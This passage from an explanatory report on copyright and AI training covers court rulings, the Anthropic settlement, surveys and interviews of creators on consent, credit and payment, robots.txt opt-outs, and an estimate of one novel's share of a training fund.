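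Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Judge Joanna Smith disagreed, because the model did not store Getty's pictures, but she gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was a copy. Getty also won a narrow point on trade marks, because some early outputs included its watermark.

The London and Munich rulings, which seem to conflict, were based on different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output particular lyrics, while Smith accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures at issue. Models memorise some works and not others, so a court deciding whether a model is a copy may need to consider each work separately.

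The UK government has not legislated to settle the question. Britain's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In 2024 ministers proposed a broad exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, says it no longer prefers this option, after most respondents to its consultation rejected it. The government says it will not change the law until it is confident that the change would help both the economy and UK citizens.

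Wilkins (2026) notes in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that any future exception would cover only lawfully acquired works and might come with a payment scheme set by law. In the meantime, a company can train a commercial model without licences in a more permissive country and then offer it to British users.

### One novelist, three ways to get a book

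Anthropic copied four novels by Andrea Bartz, the first author named in the case against the company. According to the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of *The Lost Night* and *The Herd*, and later also bought and scanned printed copies. For *We Were Never Here* and *The Spare Room*, it only bought and scanned printed copies. A third, hypothetical route would be for Anthropic to pay for a licence.

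| How the company gets the novel | Legal position under Alsup's ruling | What the novelist gets |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a pirated copy | Training is fair use, but keeping the copy in a permanent library is not | A share of the settlement, if the book is on the list |
| Buys and scans a printed copy | Both scanning and training are fair use | A royalty if the copy was new, nothing if it was second-hand |
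| Pays for a licence | Permission makes fair use unnecessary | Whatever her contract provides |

Alsup wrote that buying a book after stealing it does not cancel liability for the theft, though it may affect the damages. If Meta had pirated the same novel, Chhabria's reasoning could have led to a different answer from Alsup's.

In the EU, a pirated copy would fail the lawful access condition. A bought copy would probably be acceptable unless the publisher had reserved its rights, as Penguin Random House began doing on its copyright pages in 2024. If the finished model could recite the novel, even a bought copy would be a legal problem under the Munich court's reasoning.

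A model trained on a pirated file of a novel might be almost the same as one trained on a good scan, because the two texts are nearly identical once software has removed the page numbers and converted them into tokens. Nobody could tell from Claude's prose which copy Anthropic had used.

A licence doesn't guarantee that the novelist agreed, either, because publishers sometimes hold the rights and can sign a deal without asking the author. In 2024 some academics learned from news reports that Taylor & Francis, which publishes their journals, had licensed their work to Microsoft.

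### What a user can infer

Whether training a chatbot is legal depends on the country, the company and the copies involved. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed even though they sat in the same courthouse. Even a clear ruling that training was lawful would not show that the creators had agreed to it or been paid or credited. Whether creators should be asked, paid or credited is a moral question that a finding of fair use doesn't answer.

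The developer's defence also does not protect the user. If the daughter who drafted her father's obituary with a chatbot publishes a poem it generated that closely copies a living poet's, she may have infringed copyright herself. Under American law, not knowing that the poem was copied is no defence, though it can reduce the damages.

Hearing that the matter "is being litigated" tells a user even less, because anyone can sue and no court has finished deciding the case. Companies and their opponents both try to influence how the public sees a pending case. *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (Esfandiari, 2026) reported that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that urged a New York court to find training fair use. OpenAI chose the excerpts, so they show that it has supporters but not how the judge will rule.

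Some cases also end without resolving the legal question. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports that the deal closed the case without setting a precedent for the industry. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw its models, so people could keep using Claude.

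## What surveys of creators have found

Since 2023, writers' organisations, academics, a software company and the British government have surveyed creators about AI developers training on their work. Large majorities want developers to ask permission and to disclose what they use. Creators disagree much more about licensing, and about who should own pictures that imitate them. Most of the organisers had an interest in particular answers, so the exact wording of the questions matters as much as the percentages.

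### Writers

The Authors Guild, the largest professional body for American writers, ran an early survey in 2023, which more than 1,700 authors answered. According to its announcement, *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated*, 90 per cent thought developers should pay them for training on their work and 86 per cent wanted credit. Sixty-five per cent supported collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses many authors' works together and shares out the fees, and 27 per cent were unsure. The Guild did not explain in the announcement how it recruited them.

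The largest survey is British. ALCS's *A Brave New World?* covers 13,574 responses to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for uses such as photocopying and passes them on to writers. The society emailed its members and promoted the survey on social media between 27 June and 16 August 2024. It launched the results in Parliament that December, according to The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns*. About 38 per cent of the writers described themselves as authors and 31 per cent as academics. Some 43 per cent were 65 or older, and only 16 people were under 25. These were the main questions about training:

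- Have AI models "been trained on your works?" To their knowledge, 8 per cent said yes and 15 per cent no, while 77 per cent didn't know.
- If so, "do you feel you should be asked for your permission?" 91 per cent said yes, 3 per cent no.
- "Would you want to be credited?" 87 per cent said yes, 2 per cent no.
- "Would you still want or expect to be remunerated", even without credit? 96 per cent said yes, 4 per cent no.
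- Would you support a licence that lets developers train AI systems on writers' works? 48 per cent said yes, 17 per cent no and 35 per cent weren't sure.

Publishers Weekly treated these answers as conditions, reporting that authors did not necessarily oppose training if they had given permission, were paid fairly and received credit. But ALCS asked about permission, payment and credit separately, and never asked whether writers would accept training if a developer offered all three. A writer who wants training banned could have answered yes to each question. The 96 per cent also comes from the only question in the list without a "don't know" or "not sure" option.

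The society's summary gives a much higher figure for licensing, 81 per cent. That question asked whether writers would want to be part of the arrangement if the society had secured compensation. When the society asked the same people whether they would support a training licence, 48 per cent said yes, but that figure appears only in the data tables at the back.

The finding that 77 per cent didn't know whether AI companies had trained on their work is more straightforward, but it may already be out of date. The 15 per cent who said no can hardly have been certain either, since most developers don't publish a list of the works they use. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a later survey in which 59 per cent of UK novelists said they knew that developers had trained on their work without permission or payment. Novelists are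 only part of the society's membership, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but authors may have learned more between the surveys. In March 2025 *The Atlantic* published a tool that let authors search for their own titles in Library Genesis, one of the pirate collections in the Anthropic case.

Academic authors gave more varied answers when they could reply in their own words. In late 2024 the MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its book authors whether, and on what conditions, they would support the licensing and use of their work to train language models. The press wanted the answers to guide its own dealings with AI companies. More than 850 authors wrote back. Brand, Carrera and colleagues, one of whom directs the press, describe the results:

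- Half were open to licensing on certain conditions, usually payment and reliable credit.
- About 10 per cent were undecided.
- 3 per cent supported use without consent, payment or credit.
- Another 3 per cent supported use without consent or payment, as long as developers credited them.

That leaves roughly a third, most of whom presumably objected, though Brand and colleagues don't say how many. They write that "a clear majority" supported well-designed partnerships with developers, which overstates a figure of 50 per cent. Some authors in that half disliked training but thought it inevitable and wanted to be paid for it. Brand and colleagues also call credit a non-negotiable demand, though most authors said only that they would prefer it. Several authors doubted that a model could credit anybody reliably, for the same reason that Ben's and Cara's influence on "calm" is so hard to measure.

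### Artists, designers and photographers

Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, analysed complete answers from 459 people who identified as artists or worked in the arts. They recruited about half between March and September 2023 through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, and emails to artists' groups. The other half came from a paid panel run by the survey company Qualtrics.

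Of the 459 respondents, 80 per cent agreed that developers should have to disclose in detail the art and images they train on. Sixty-two per cent saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 45 per cent saw them as a positive development for art, and 22 per cent agreed with both statements.

The artists were much less united on ownership. Lovato and colleagues asked them to imagine that somebody had used a model to make a picture recognisably in their own style. Then they asked, as separate questions, whether the picture should belong to the artist, the user or the model's maker:

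- 41 per cent agreed that it should belong to the artist.
- 39 per cent agreed that it should belong to the user.
- 27 per cent agreed that it should belong to the model's maker.

The figures add up to more than 100 because respondents could agree with more than one option. Artists who had used such tools were more likely to favour the user. Many artists would therefore not think that the café's harbour poster should belong to the living painter whose style appeared in it.

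The most surprising results concern payment. Offered several options, 51 per cent of the artists chose one that paid them nothing. Lovato and colleagues conclude that these artists cared about who profits from their work, but the figures support this for only some of them. About 29 per cent objected to companies, or anyone, profiting from their art, and another 22 per cent would donate their work or didn't need to profit. About 37 per cent wanted money, such as a flat fee or a share of profits.

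Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed answers from 252 practising artists in the United States who took the same survey. They found 137 combinations of views on threat, benefit, disclosure, ownership and payment. Only 7 per cent of the artists held the most common combination. This group thought AI was both a threat and a benefit, wanted disclosure, claimed ownership of pictures in their style and would still donate their work for training. The number of combinations depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the answers, but the artists' views varied too much to be summed up as "what artists want".

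Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, including illustrators, graphic designers, photographers, video professionals and independent content creators. Adobe makes Photoshop and sells its own generative tools. It excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI, and sorted the rest into four groups:

| Group | Share of sample | What they said about AI |
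|---|---|---|
| AI Champions | 25% | 78% call it very positive for their work |
| Enthusiastic Converts | 24% | 90% call it positive |
| Pragmatic Middle | 41% | 86% call it positive |
| Deliberate Skeptics | 10% | 56% call it negative |

The 86 per cent therefore applies to about 800 people, not the whole sample. Across all groups, the share who called AI positive for their work was slightly lower, but at least three-quarters.

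Adobe also asked whether people agreed that developers should not train AI models on artists' work without consent. In the Pragmatic Middle, 92 per cent agreed, as did 97 per cent of the Deliberate Skeptics. Adobe gives no figure for the two keenest groups, which make up half the sample, so the overall share could be from 47 to 96 per cent. It is probably well above 47 per cent, because many people agreed strongly. Among professionals, the share who agreed strongly ranged from 32 per cent in video to 48 per cent in illustration.

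### The British consultation

Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the British government asked the public to choose among four policies on copyright and AI:

- leave the law as it is
- require licences for training in all cases
- allow data mining, including training, without an opt-out
- allow it unless the owner opts out, which was the option ministers preferred

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of the roughly 10,000 people who answered through the online form supported requiring licences in all cases. In its final report in March 2026, the government also tried to include the preferences of those who had replied by email. Across all 11,520 responses, support for licences fell to 81 per cent, and support for leaving the law unchanged rose from 7 to 10 per cent. Well under half of the 1,410 emails therefore named the licensing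 option, though not all of them stated a preference.

Support for the government's own proposal was 3 per cent either way. This is strong evidence of opposition, but it does not show what the country, or even all creators, think, because anyone could respond and most who did spoke for rightsholders and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. Just under a third of the responses followed templates from campaigning organisations, and officials counted each one separately. People who send a template letter may sincerely agree with it, but the number of letters also depends on how well the campaign reached its supporters.

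The options of leaving the law alone and requiring licences also overlapped. British law already restricts commercial training, and many people who chose licensing were content with the law and mainly wanted transparency and better enforcement. Across the two options, 91 per cent wanted no new exception for training.

### Earnings

In October 2026 the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO), whose members license copying on behalf of authors and publishers, published a global survey of nearly 2,000 respondents. Albanese (2026), in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*, reports four results:

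- More than 90 per cent agreed that generative AI "has directly and negatively impacted" rightsholders' earnings.
- More than 75 per cent believed it would displace creative workers.
- 96 per cent thought current copyright law did not protect them adequately.
- More than half believed that licences for AI use would greatly improve their economic situation.

IFRRO's members helped to find the respondents. One member, Australia's Copyright Agency, published its *Call for responses to short survey on market impact of generative AI* (2026) on 3 July and asked for answers by 8 July. The form took about five minutes, and IFRRO required an email address to limit duplicate responses. Copyright Agency told writers and visual artists to select "Author", which IFRRO used to mean any kind of creator. People who belong to a licensing body and answer its call within five days are likely to care more about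 copyright than most.

Agreeing that AI has hurt rightsholders' earnings is also different from having personally lost money. In the University of Cambridge survey of UK novelists, 39 per cent said that generative AI had already reduced their own income, which is a large share but far below 90 per cent.

The main surveys, in order of date, are:

| Organiser or researchers | Date | Who answered | Main results |
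|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | 2023 | Over 1,700 authors | 90% want payment and 86% credit; 65% support collective licensing |
| Lovato and colleagues | March–September 2023 | 459 artists, from open invitations and a paid panel | 80% want disclosure; 41% would give ownership of imitations to the artist, 39% to the user and 27% to the model's maker |
| ALCS | June–August 2024 | 13,574 writers and estates, from emails and social media | 77% don't know if developers used their work; 91% want to be asked, 96% paid and 87% credited; 48% support a training licence |
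| Brand and colleagues, for the MIT Press | Late 2024 | Over 850 of about 6,000 book authors | 50% open to licensing on conditions; 6% accept use without consent |
| UK government | December 2024–February 2025 | 11,520 responses, open to anyone | 81% for licences in all cases (88% on the online form alone) |
| Adobe | Published June 2026 | Nearly 2,000 creative workers in three countries, all with some knowledge of AI | In the largest group, 86% call AI positive for their work and 92% oppose training without consent |
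| IFRRO, reported by Albanese | Published October 2026 | Nearly 2,000 respondents, recruited at least partly through licensing bodies | Over 90% say AI has hurt rightsholders' earnings; 96% say copyright protects them inadequately |

### How far self-selection could distort the results

None of the surveys used a random sample of creators, which would be difficult to draw because nobody has a list of all creators. Lovato and colleagues came closest, with a sample that roughly matched the American art workforce in age, sex and ethnicity. In the other surveys, the people who answered may differ a great deal from those who ignored the invitation. In the MIT Press survey, the half of respondents who were open to licensing were about 425 people, or 7 per cent of the authors the press asked.

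Self-selection makes some of the results much less reliable than others. If only half of all British writers wanted developers to ask permission, those writers would have to be about ten times as likely as the rest to answer the survey for ALCS to get 91 per cent. Some such bias is likely, but hardly that much. The finding that 48 per cent supported a training licence is far less secure, because if the true figure were 40 per cent, supporters would need to be only about 1.4 times as likely to answer.

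The Alliance of Independent Authors points out that writers who answer a survey from a body that collects licence fees are probably interested in them. If so, support for a licence among writers in general may be below 48 per cent.

The surveys also differed widely in the proportion of respondents who used AI, and users tend to see the technology differently from non-users. In ALCS's survey, only 9 per cent had knowingly used AI in their writing. The Alliance of Independent Authors thought the question too vague, and ALCS's older membership may also partly explain the low figure. The Alliance reports that 61 per cent of writers used AI in a 2025 survey by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the website Bernoff.com. Among the 291 fiction authors in that survey, every one who didn't use AI thought it unfair to train on their work, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers'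 Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). A survey that reaches few AI users will therefore probably find more opposition to training.

### What the organisers wanted and what they asked

The fee-collecting bodies would run the licences they asked about, and the Authors Guild sued OpenAI later in 2023. Adobe profits if creative workers see AI as normal and useful. These interests don't make the figures false, but a result that goes against the organiser's interest is more convincing, such as the 3 per cent support for the British government's own proposal, or the 48 per cent near the end of the ALCS data.

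Adobe's finding on consent is a less clear example. Objections to training could put people off generative tools, but they also give customers a reason to choose Adobe's own image generator, Firefly, over its rivals, because Adobe promotes it as trained on licensed and out-of-copyright material.

A more general problem with the wording is that most of the questions let creators ask for something without giving anything up. Few people would say no to being paid, so their answers give little information about how much they expect or what they would refuse. Some MIT Press authors suggested hundreds of thousands of dollars a book, while others expected pennies. For comparison, Anthropic's settlement over pirated copies came to about $3,100 a book before legal fees. A more informative question would name a sum and ask whether the creator would accept it.

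Wording probably explains much of the conflict over payment. ALCS asked writers a yes-or-no question, and 96 per cent wanted money. Lovato and colleagues gave artists a list of options that included donating their work and keeping it from commercial companies, and only 37 per cent chose money. The samples also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the options offered. But people who pick "I don't want for-profit companies to profit" from a list might well say yes to a yes-or-no question about payment, because they don't want a company to have their work for nothing.

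### Findings that hold across different designs

The most reliable finding is that creators oppose training without permission. British writers said so in yes-or-no answers, designers and photographers, most of whom use AI, agreed with a statement to that effect, and academic authors said so in their own words. In the MIT Press survey, only 6 per cent accepted use without consent. An older survey by a British screenwriters' and authors' union found that 80 per cent wanted developers to get express permission, according to Publishers Weekly's *Writers Guild of Great Britain Publishes Report on AI*. The percentage varies with the question, but every survey that asked creators about consent found that few would accept training without it.

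Demand for disclosure is nearly as consistent. In the union's survey, 82 per cent favoured a record of training data, close to the 80 per cent among the artists Lovato and colleagues surveyed. The UK government also reports that most respondents to its consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources. The evidence of demand for credit comes only from writers, in three surveys.

Many creators also like or use generative tools while objecting to how developers train them. These include Adobe's Pragmatic Middle and the artists who called AI both a threat and a positive development. Creators can therefore oppose unlicensed training without opposing AI, and can use a chatbot without consenting to such training.

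Support for licensing is weaker and depends on the question. Of those surveyed, 65 per cent of American authors supported it in 2023, as did about half of British writers and MIT Press authors in 2024. More than a quarter of the American authors and about a third of the British writers were unsure. These results suggest that many creators would consider a licence, but not that creators as a group want one.

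Several other results each come from a single survey, which anyone repeating them should name. Only Lovato and colleagues asked artists who should own imitations of their style, and only they found that half didn't need payment. Only IFRRO's survey found that more than 90 per cent of respondents thought AI had hurt rightsholders' earnings.

### Creators the surveys missed

The people in these surveys mostly publish books, or make pictures or videos for a living, and are easy to reach through publishers, unions and licensing bodies. But ordinary web pages made up about three-quarters of Olmo 3's main training mix, and the people who wrote them include hobbyists, forum users and people who reviewed a restaurant once. No professional body could have invited most of them to a survey. Amateurs may care less about payment, since they never expected any, and more about privacy or about companies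 profiting from something they gave away.

Programmers are another gap, although the same mix contained far more code than Wikipedia text. Many release their code under licences that already allow anyone to reuse it, often as long as they get credit. They are also among the heaviest users of generative tools, so their views might differ sharply from those of novelists. Musicians are scarce too, making up only nine of the 252 artists whose answers Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein reanalysed.

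Most of the detailed evidence also comes from Britain and the United States, and may not hold elsewhere. Adobe found that only 30 per cent of creative professionals in Japan were excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent in the United States. The MIT Press and IFRRO surveys had respondents in many countries, but Brand and colleagues and Albanese give no breakdown by country.

Surveys of creators can draw few responses even when they are widely promoted. Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025) reports 120 complete responses after an appeal to the audiences of three organisations by email and on four social networks.

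## Creators' reasons and conditions

Surveys show that most creators want developers to ask before training on their work, but they reveal little about why, or under what conditions those who refuse would agree. Researchers have learned more from long interviews and written comments. These studies are good evidence of the reasons creators have. But they involve few people, mostly in North America and Europe, and none used a random sample, so they are poor evidence of how common each reason is.

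Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada for about an hour each. They chose a varied group that included novelists, poets, essayists and fan-fiction writers. Some made a living from writing, while one had earned $20 from poetry in a lifetime. Some used language models regularly and others had never tried one. Gero and colleagues identified three principles in the writers' reasoning and named them the creative chain, respect and the human element. These principles often conflicted with what the writers expected to happen in practice.

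### What the writers valued

The creative chain is the idea that writers learn by reading, imitating and reworking one another. Most of the writers accepted this, and several thought they had a duty to make their work available to learners. For that reason, six of them felt ambivalent or positive about AI training despite their other worries.

Writers disagreed about whether training a language model is like the ways people already build on each other's work. Some compared it to a film adaptation or fan fiction, others to a student's imitation or to finding their own sentences uncredited in somebody else's book. These comparisons carry different expectations about permission and payment, but each involves a person who read the work and wanted to do something with it. Visual artists make similar distinctions. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer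 artists, describes communities where people share template drawings, called bases, for others to trace. Tracing any other drawing is taboo, because its maker probably didn't want that.

To these writers, respect meant recognising that a book takes time and skill. A romance novelist thought training was most like selling foreign rights, which authors negotiate by contract. Those who earned most of their income from creative writing were the most likely to want respect in the form of money. Other writers cared more about what a text contained. One described a colleague's non-fiction book that included accounts of assault, and found it haunting that the colleague's words about the attacker were now in a model. Paying the colleague would not remove that objection.

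The human element is the value that comes from one person writing for another. One writer called it "a cheat code" to ask a model for a scene in Cormac McCarthy's voice, since McCarthy had spent his whole life developing that voice. Writers who used language models in their work also believed in the human element, but they thought they remained in control because a model had no intentions of its own.

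### Welcoming inclusion, and fearing it

One novelist and journalist, who had never used a language model, was delighted to have influenced one and said, "that's my place in history more than any encyclopedia entry". A poet liked the idea of contributing to the future. Some writers from racial groups under-represented in literature and in models' outputs wanted their work in the training data because they thought the models needed more diversity.

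A Black writer in the same study feared the opposite, that a model blending many sources encourages the idea of a universal art without race, and that this idea would mostly benefit white people in power. Both views assume that a model's training data affects whose experience it represents, but they differ over whether blending preserves that experience.

Other writers feared that their work would lose its context. A novelist did not want a model to learn from early books and preserve a voice the novelist hoped to outgrow. Another writer, who had published essays throughout their gender transition, was comfortable with people reading the old ones online, where readers can see the dates. They worried that somebody could prompt a model for the same material without the dates and use it against trans people. The risk is greater for writers whose names people type into prompts, since one little-known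 writer's work usually changes a model very little.

### What the writers expected to happen

The writers also had realistic expectations, which Gero and colleagues grouped as lack of control, effects on the industry, and scale. A science fiction novelist found their work in Books3 and emailed an agent, who had received the same complaint dozens of times that week and knew of no way to opt out. A fantasy novelist would have considered agreeing if nobody could use the model to write competing novels, but expected users to lie about what they were writing. Several would gladly have helped a model that taught people to read, but had no say in who built models or for what purpose.

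Most writers in the study thought that language models did not yet write well enough to compete with them directly. They worried more about beginners, because magazine editors were already sorting through piles of generated stories. These findings may have dated faster than the rest of the study. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained on master's programmes. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers preferred the AI trained on copyrighted books. Writing a good excerpt is far easier than sustaining a novel, but a writer who agreed to training because models wrote badly would have reason to reconsider.

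Many writers wanted developers to ask permission, pay them or credit them, but gave up on the question because of the scale of the training data. They thought that nobody could ask everyone, that payments would be tiny and that no user would read a list of hundreds of thousands of names. Some stopped following the subject. Gero and colleagues conclude that most of the 33 writers objected to how companies had built language models so far, not to training on creative writing in principle.

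### Writers with less security

*Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) reports more uniform opposition. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 137 people who had earned money from fiction and invited them to explain their answers in writing. Lamb, who is openly queer and disabled, recruited through writers' online groups, and 54 of the respondents were both queer and disabled. The researchers studied this group first, closely analysing the comments of 16 of them.

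The group's median income from writing was $695.50, against $3,000 for the other respondents, although both had been writing for about the same length of time. Seventy-two per cent of the group expected generative AI to have very negative effects on the industry, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Their main concern was precarity, meaning work so insecure that one setback can end a career. Advances were low and publishers were merging before chatbots existed. Generated books then flooded the self-publishing market, and the magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close to submissions for a time in 2023.

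Training without permission angers writers who earn very little from copyright partly because their livelihoods are precarious. For most of these writers, the rights in their work are the only thing they have to sell. They regarded any use of a language model as plagiarism. One compared generative AI to "a machine that would eat my ice cream for me", and several said they would not want the tools even if the ethical problems disappeared, because generated writing has no "soul". Lamb and colleagues take this to mean a writer's conscious wish to communicate something.

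Sound designers, who create effects and atmospheres for films and games, were more divided about using AI. Garcia and Reiss (2026) surveyed 76 audio professionals in 21 countries for *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences*. Thirty-eight per cent were undecided about adopting AI tools, 34 per cent were willing and 26 per cent were opposed. They then interviewed 20 of the respondents: nine sound designers, seven music producers and four researchers. The interviewees wanted help with dull jobs such as cleaning up recordings and searching sound libraries, but wanted to make the creative decisions themselves.

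Their conditions covered how the tool was made as well as how it was used. Many distrusted products whose makers would not disclose the training data, and feared that a tool might learn from their sessions and then compete with them for contracts. Garcia and Reiss recommend that every commercial audio tool come with a report on the origin and copyright status of its training data, and that companies train on customers' work only if the customers opt in.

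Garcia and Reiss also argue that the resistance does not come from ignorance, since 80 per cent of respondents claimed at least a partial understanding of how such tools work. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and the published figures don't show whether the opponents were among those who claimed to understand.

### Consent, credit and compensation

Campaigners often sum up creators' demands as "consent, credit and compensation". Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017, in a campaign to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, define the three terms for AI training, and each can occur without the other two:

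| Term | What it requires | A case with only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The creator agrees freely, knowing how the developer will use the work | A poet lets a non-profit train on her poems for nothing and without naming her |
| Credit | The developer publicly acknowledges the creator's contribution to the model | A company trains on pirated novels and publishes a list of their authors |
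| Compensation | The creator receives money or something else of value for the use | A publisher licenses a novel for training without asking the novelist, then pays her a share |

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 people: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. All 20 wanted compensation and almost all wanted developers to ask for consent, but only some wanted credit. Some of those who refused credit thought nobody would recognise their names. Some worked for companies that owned their output, and thought any credit should go to the company. Others did not want a public link to outputs they could not control. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

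Credit that a creator can't decline may harm the person it is supposed to honour. In French and German law, an author's right to be named already includes a right to publish anonymously. A fair AI developer would have to ask creators whether they wanted credit before giving it.

Many employees thought their salaries covered AI training on what they made at work, at least until they left the company. They felt much more strongly about personal projects. One product designer did not mind his employer using his work designs, but he would never want anyone to profit from things he made for himself, and no fee would replace his consent for those.

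Consent also has to be free. One software engineer said that employees could not really refuse because the company owned their code. A freelancer who needs the next job is in a similar position. Collective agreements could help, since a union or works council can refuse on behalf of people for whom refusing alone would be too risky. But few of the interviewees belonged to a union, and competition law often prevents freelancers from bargaining together.

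Asking creators individually is feasible on a small scale. To build *FicSim* (2025), a dataset for measuring how similar stories are, researchers contacted each fan-fiction author, explained the project, offered a consent form and let authors withdraw at any time. The archive's rules already allowed some academic collection, so the researchers asked for more permission than the archive required. A developer collecting billions of web pages could not ask the creator of every page, but it could ask the publishers and agencies that hold large catalogues.

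### Why agreeing once may not be enough

Several of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees were willing to let companies train on their work because the tools were still poor, which was likely to change. A programmer said he would be far more reluctant if a model could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. Beginners face a related problem, because a new novelist has little power to remove a contract clause and may still be bound by it after becoming famous.

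Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend that companies ask creators for consent again as the technology advances. They add that if a creator later refuses, developers should not have to remove the work from systems they have already trained. This makes the proposal practical but limits what asking again can achieve. A writer who changes her mind can keep her next book out of the next model, but the old model still uses what it learned from her first book.

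Another approach is to ask for consent when somebody uses the model. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that consent to training is a single yes or no to every future use. Other people may also have copied an artist's picture to many other places, so no opt-out reaches every copy. A developer can also train a second model on the first one's outputs, after which nobody can trace the original artists.

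They propose a registry in which artists state what they allow. Their example starts with a user who asks a music generator for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes:

1. One program picks out the song and the singer as things that may belong to somebody.
2. A second program looks them up. Grimes is in the registry and allows people to use her voice with their own original recordings. The song is not in the registry.
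3. Her conditions don't cover other people's songs, so the system refuses and suggests a request that would meet them. The missing entry for the song would also have been enough for a refusal, because the registry treats silence as a no.

If the user uploaded their own song, the system would generate the track, record the use and make Grimes eligible for payment. Artists could change their conditions, set an end date or withdraw. This addresses the programmer's worry better than asking again about training, because withdrawal takes effect at the next request.

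The registry works only when a request refers to a specific person. Nobody can give permission for "anime" or "sad piano music", although the model learned both from people's work. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that famous artists would benefit most, that co-owners of a song may disagree and that users will try to trick the system. They say the registry would supplement consent to training, which would still matter. Sony owns one of the largest record companies, which would benefit from paid permissions for famous voices.

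Some creators would refuse under any conditions. The queer artists quoted earlier did not necessarily think that better consent would solve the ethical problems of generative AI, and many of the writers in Lamb and colleagues' study wanted it out of publishing altogether.

### Wanting to block crawlers and doing it

For now, the most common way to refuse training is a text file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should not copy, though obeying it is voluntary. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 203 artists about tools like this. More than 97 per cent wanted some way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of those who hadn't heard of it said they would probably use it.

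To see what artists do in practice, the researchers examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. Most of the sites were on commercial hosting services, many of which did not let artists edit the robots.txt file. Squarespace offered a single button for refusing AI crawlers, which 49 of its 293 artists (17 per cent) had switched on.

The 75 and 17 per cent figures come from different people, and one is based on promises made just after reading an explanation, so the gap between them only roughly measures how many people fail to do what they intend. But there was a similar gap within the survey. Of 38 artists who had personal websites and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how.

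Whether an artist's site refuses AI crawlers can depend more on the host's default setting than on the artist's opinion. Every site hosted by Carbonmade refused two major AI crawlers because the company had set the robots.txt file that way, while no site on ArtStation refused them. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing software or search-optimisation tools generate at least a tenth of all robots.txt files. A developer therefore can't assume that an artist agreed because their site has no refusal, and a refusal may be the host's decision. Large organisations use the file more deliberately. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites stopped blocking OpenAI's crawler, and many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with the company.

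Refusing is also less effective than artists would like. Liu and colleagues set up two test sites with robots.txt files telling AI crawlers to stay away. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine crawlers visited on their own. Seven obeyed the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl, while ByteDance's read it and ignored it. The ninth, a ChatGPT crawler, visited once without checking the file but obeyed it in a separate test. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers that fetch pages for third-party apps inside ChatGPT, and only one reliably read and obeyed the file. Artists were therefore too pessimistic about whether the big companies' training crawlers would obey, but about right on the smaller apps.

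Services such as Cloudflare can block crawlers outright, even those that ignore requests to stay away. But blocking Google's main crawler also removes a site from Google's search results, which few artists can do without. Many protect the pictures instead. Of the 169 artists who had taken some action against AI, 71 per cent used Glaze, which alters an image slightly to mislead models about its style. Some of the researchers had helped to create Glaze, so their contacts may have been unusually likely to use it.

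### What one novel's share would be

One of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed, a journalist, thought a fair payment might be 23 cents and did not want a cheque for that amount. The guess was not absurd. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so an 80,000-word novel is about 107,000 tokens. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens and puts $1 billion into a fund for everyone whose work it used:

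107,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000007, or 7 billionths

7 billionths × $1,000,000,000 ≈ $7

The result depends heavily on who shares the fund:

| How the $1 billion is divided | The novel's share |
|---|---|
| By tokens, across a 15-trillion-token collection | About $7 |
| By tokens, across a collection the size of Olmo 3's main mix (5.9 trillion) | About $18 |
| Equally among the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement | About $2,070 |

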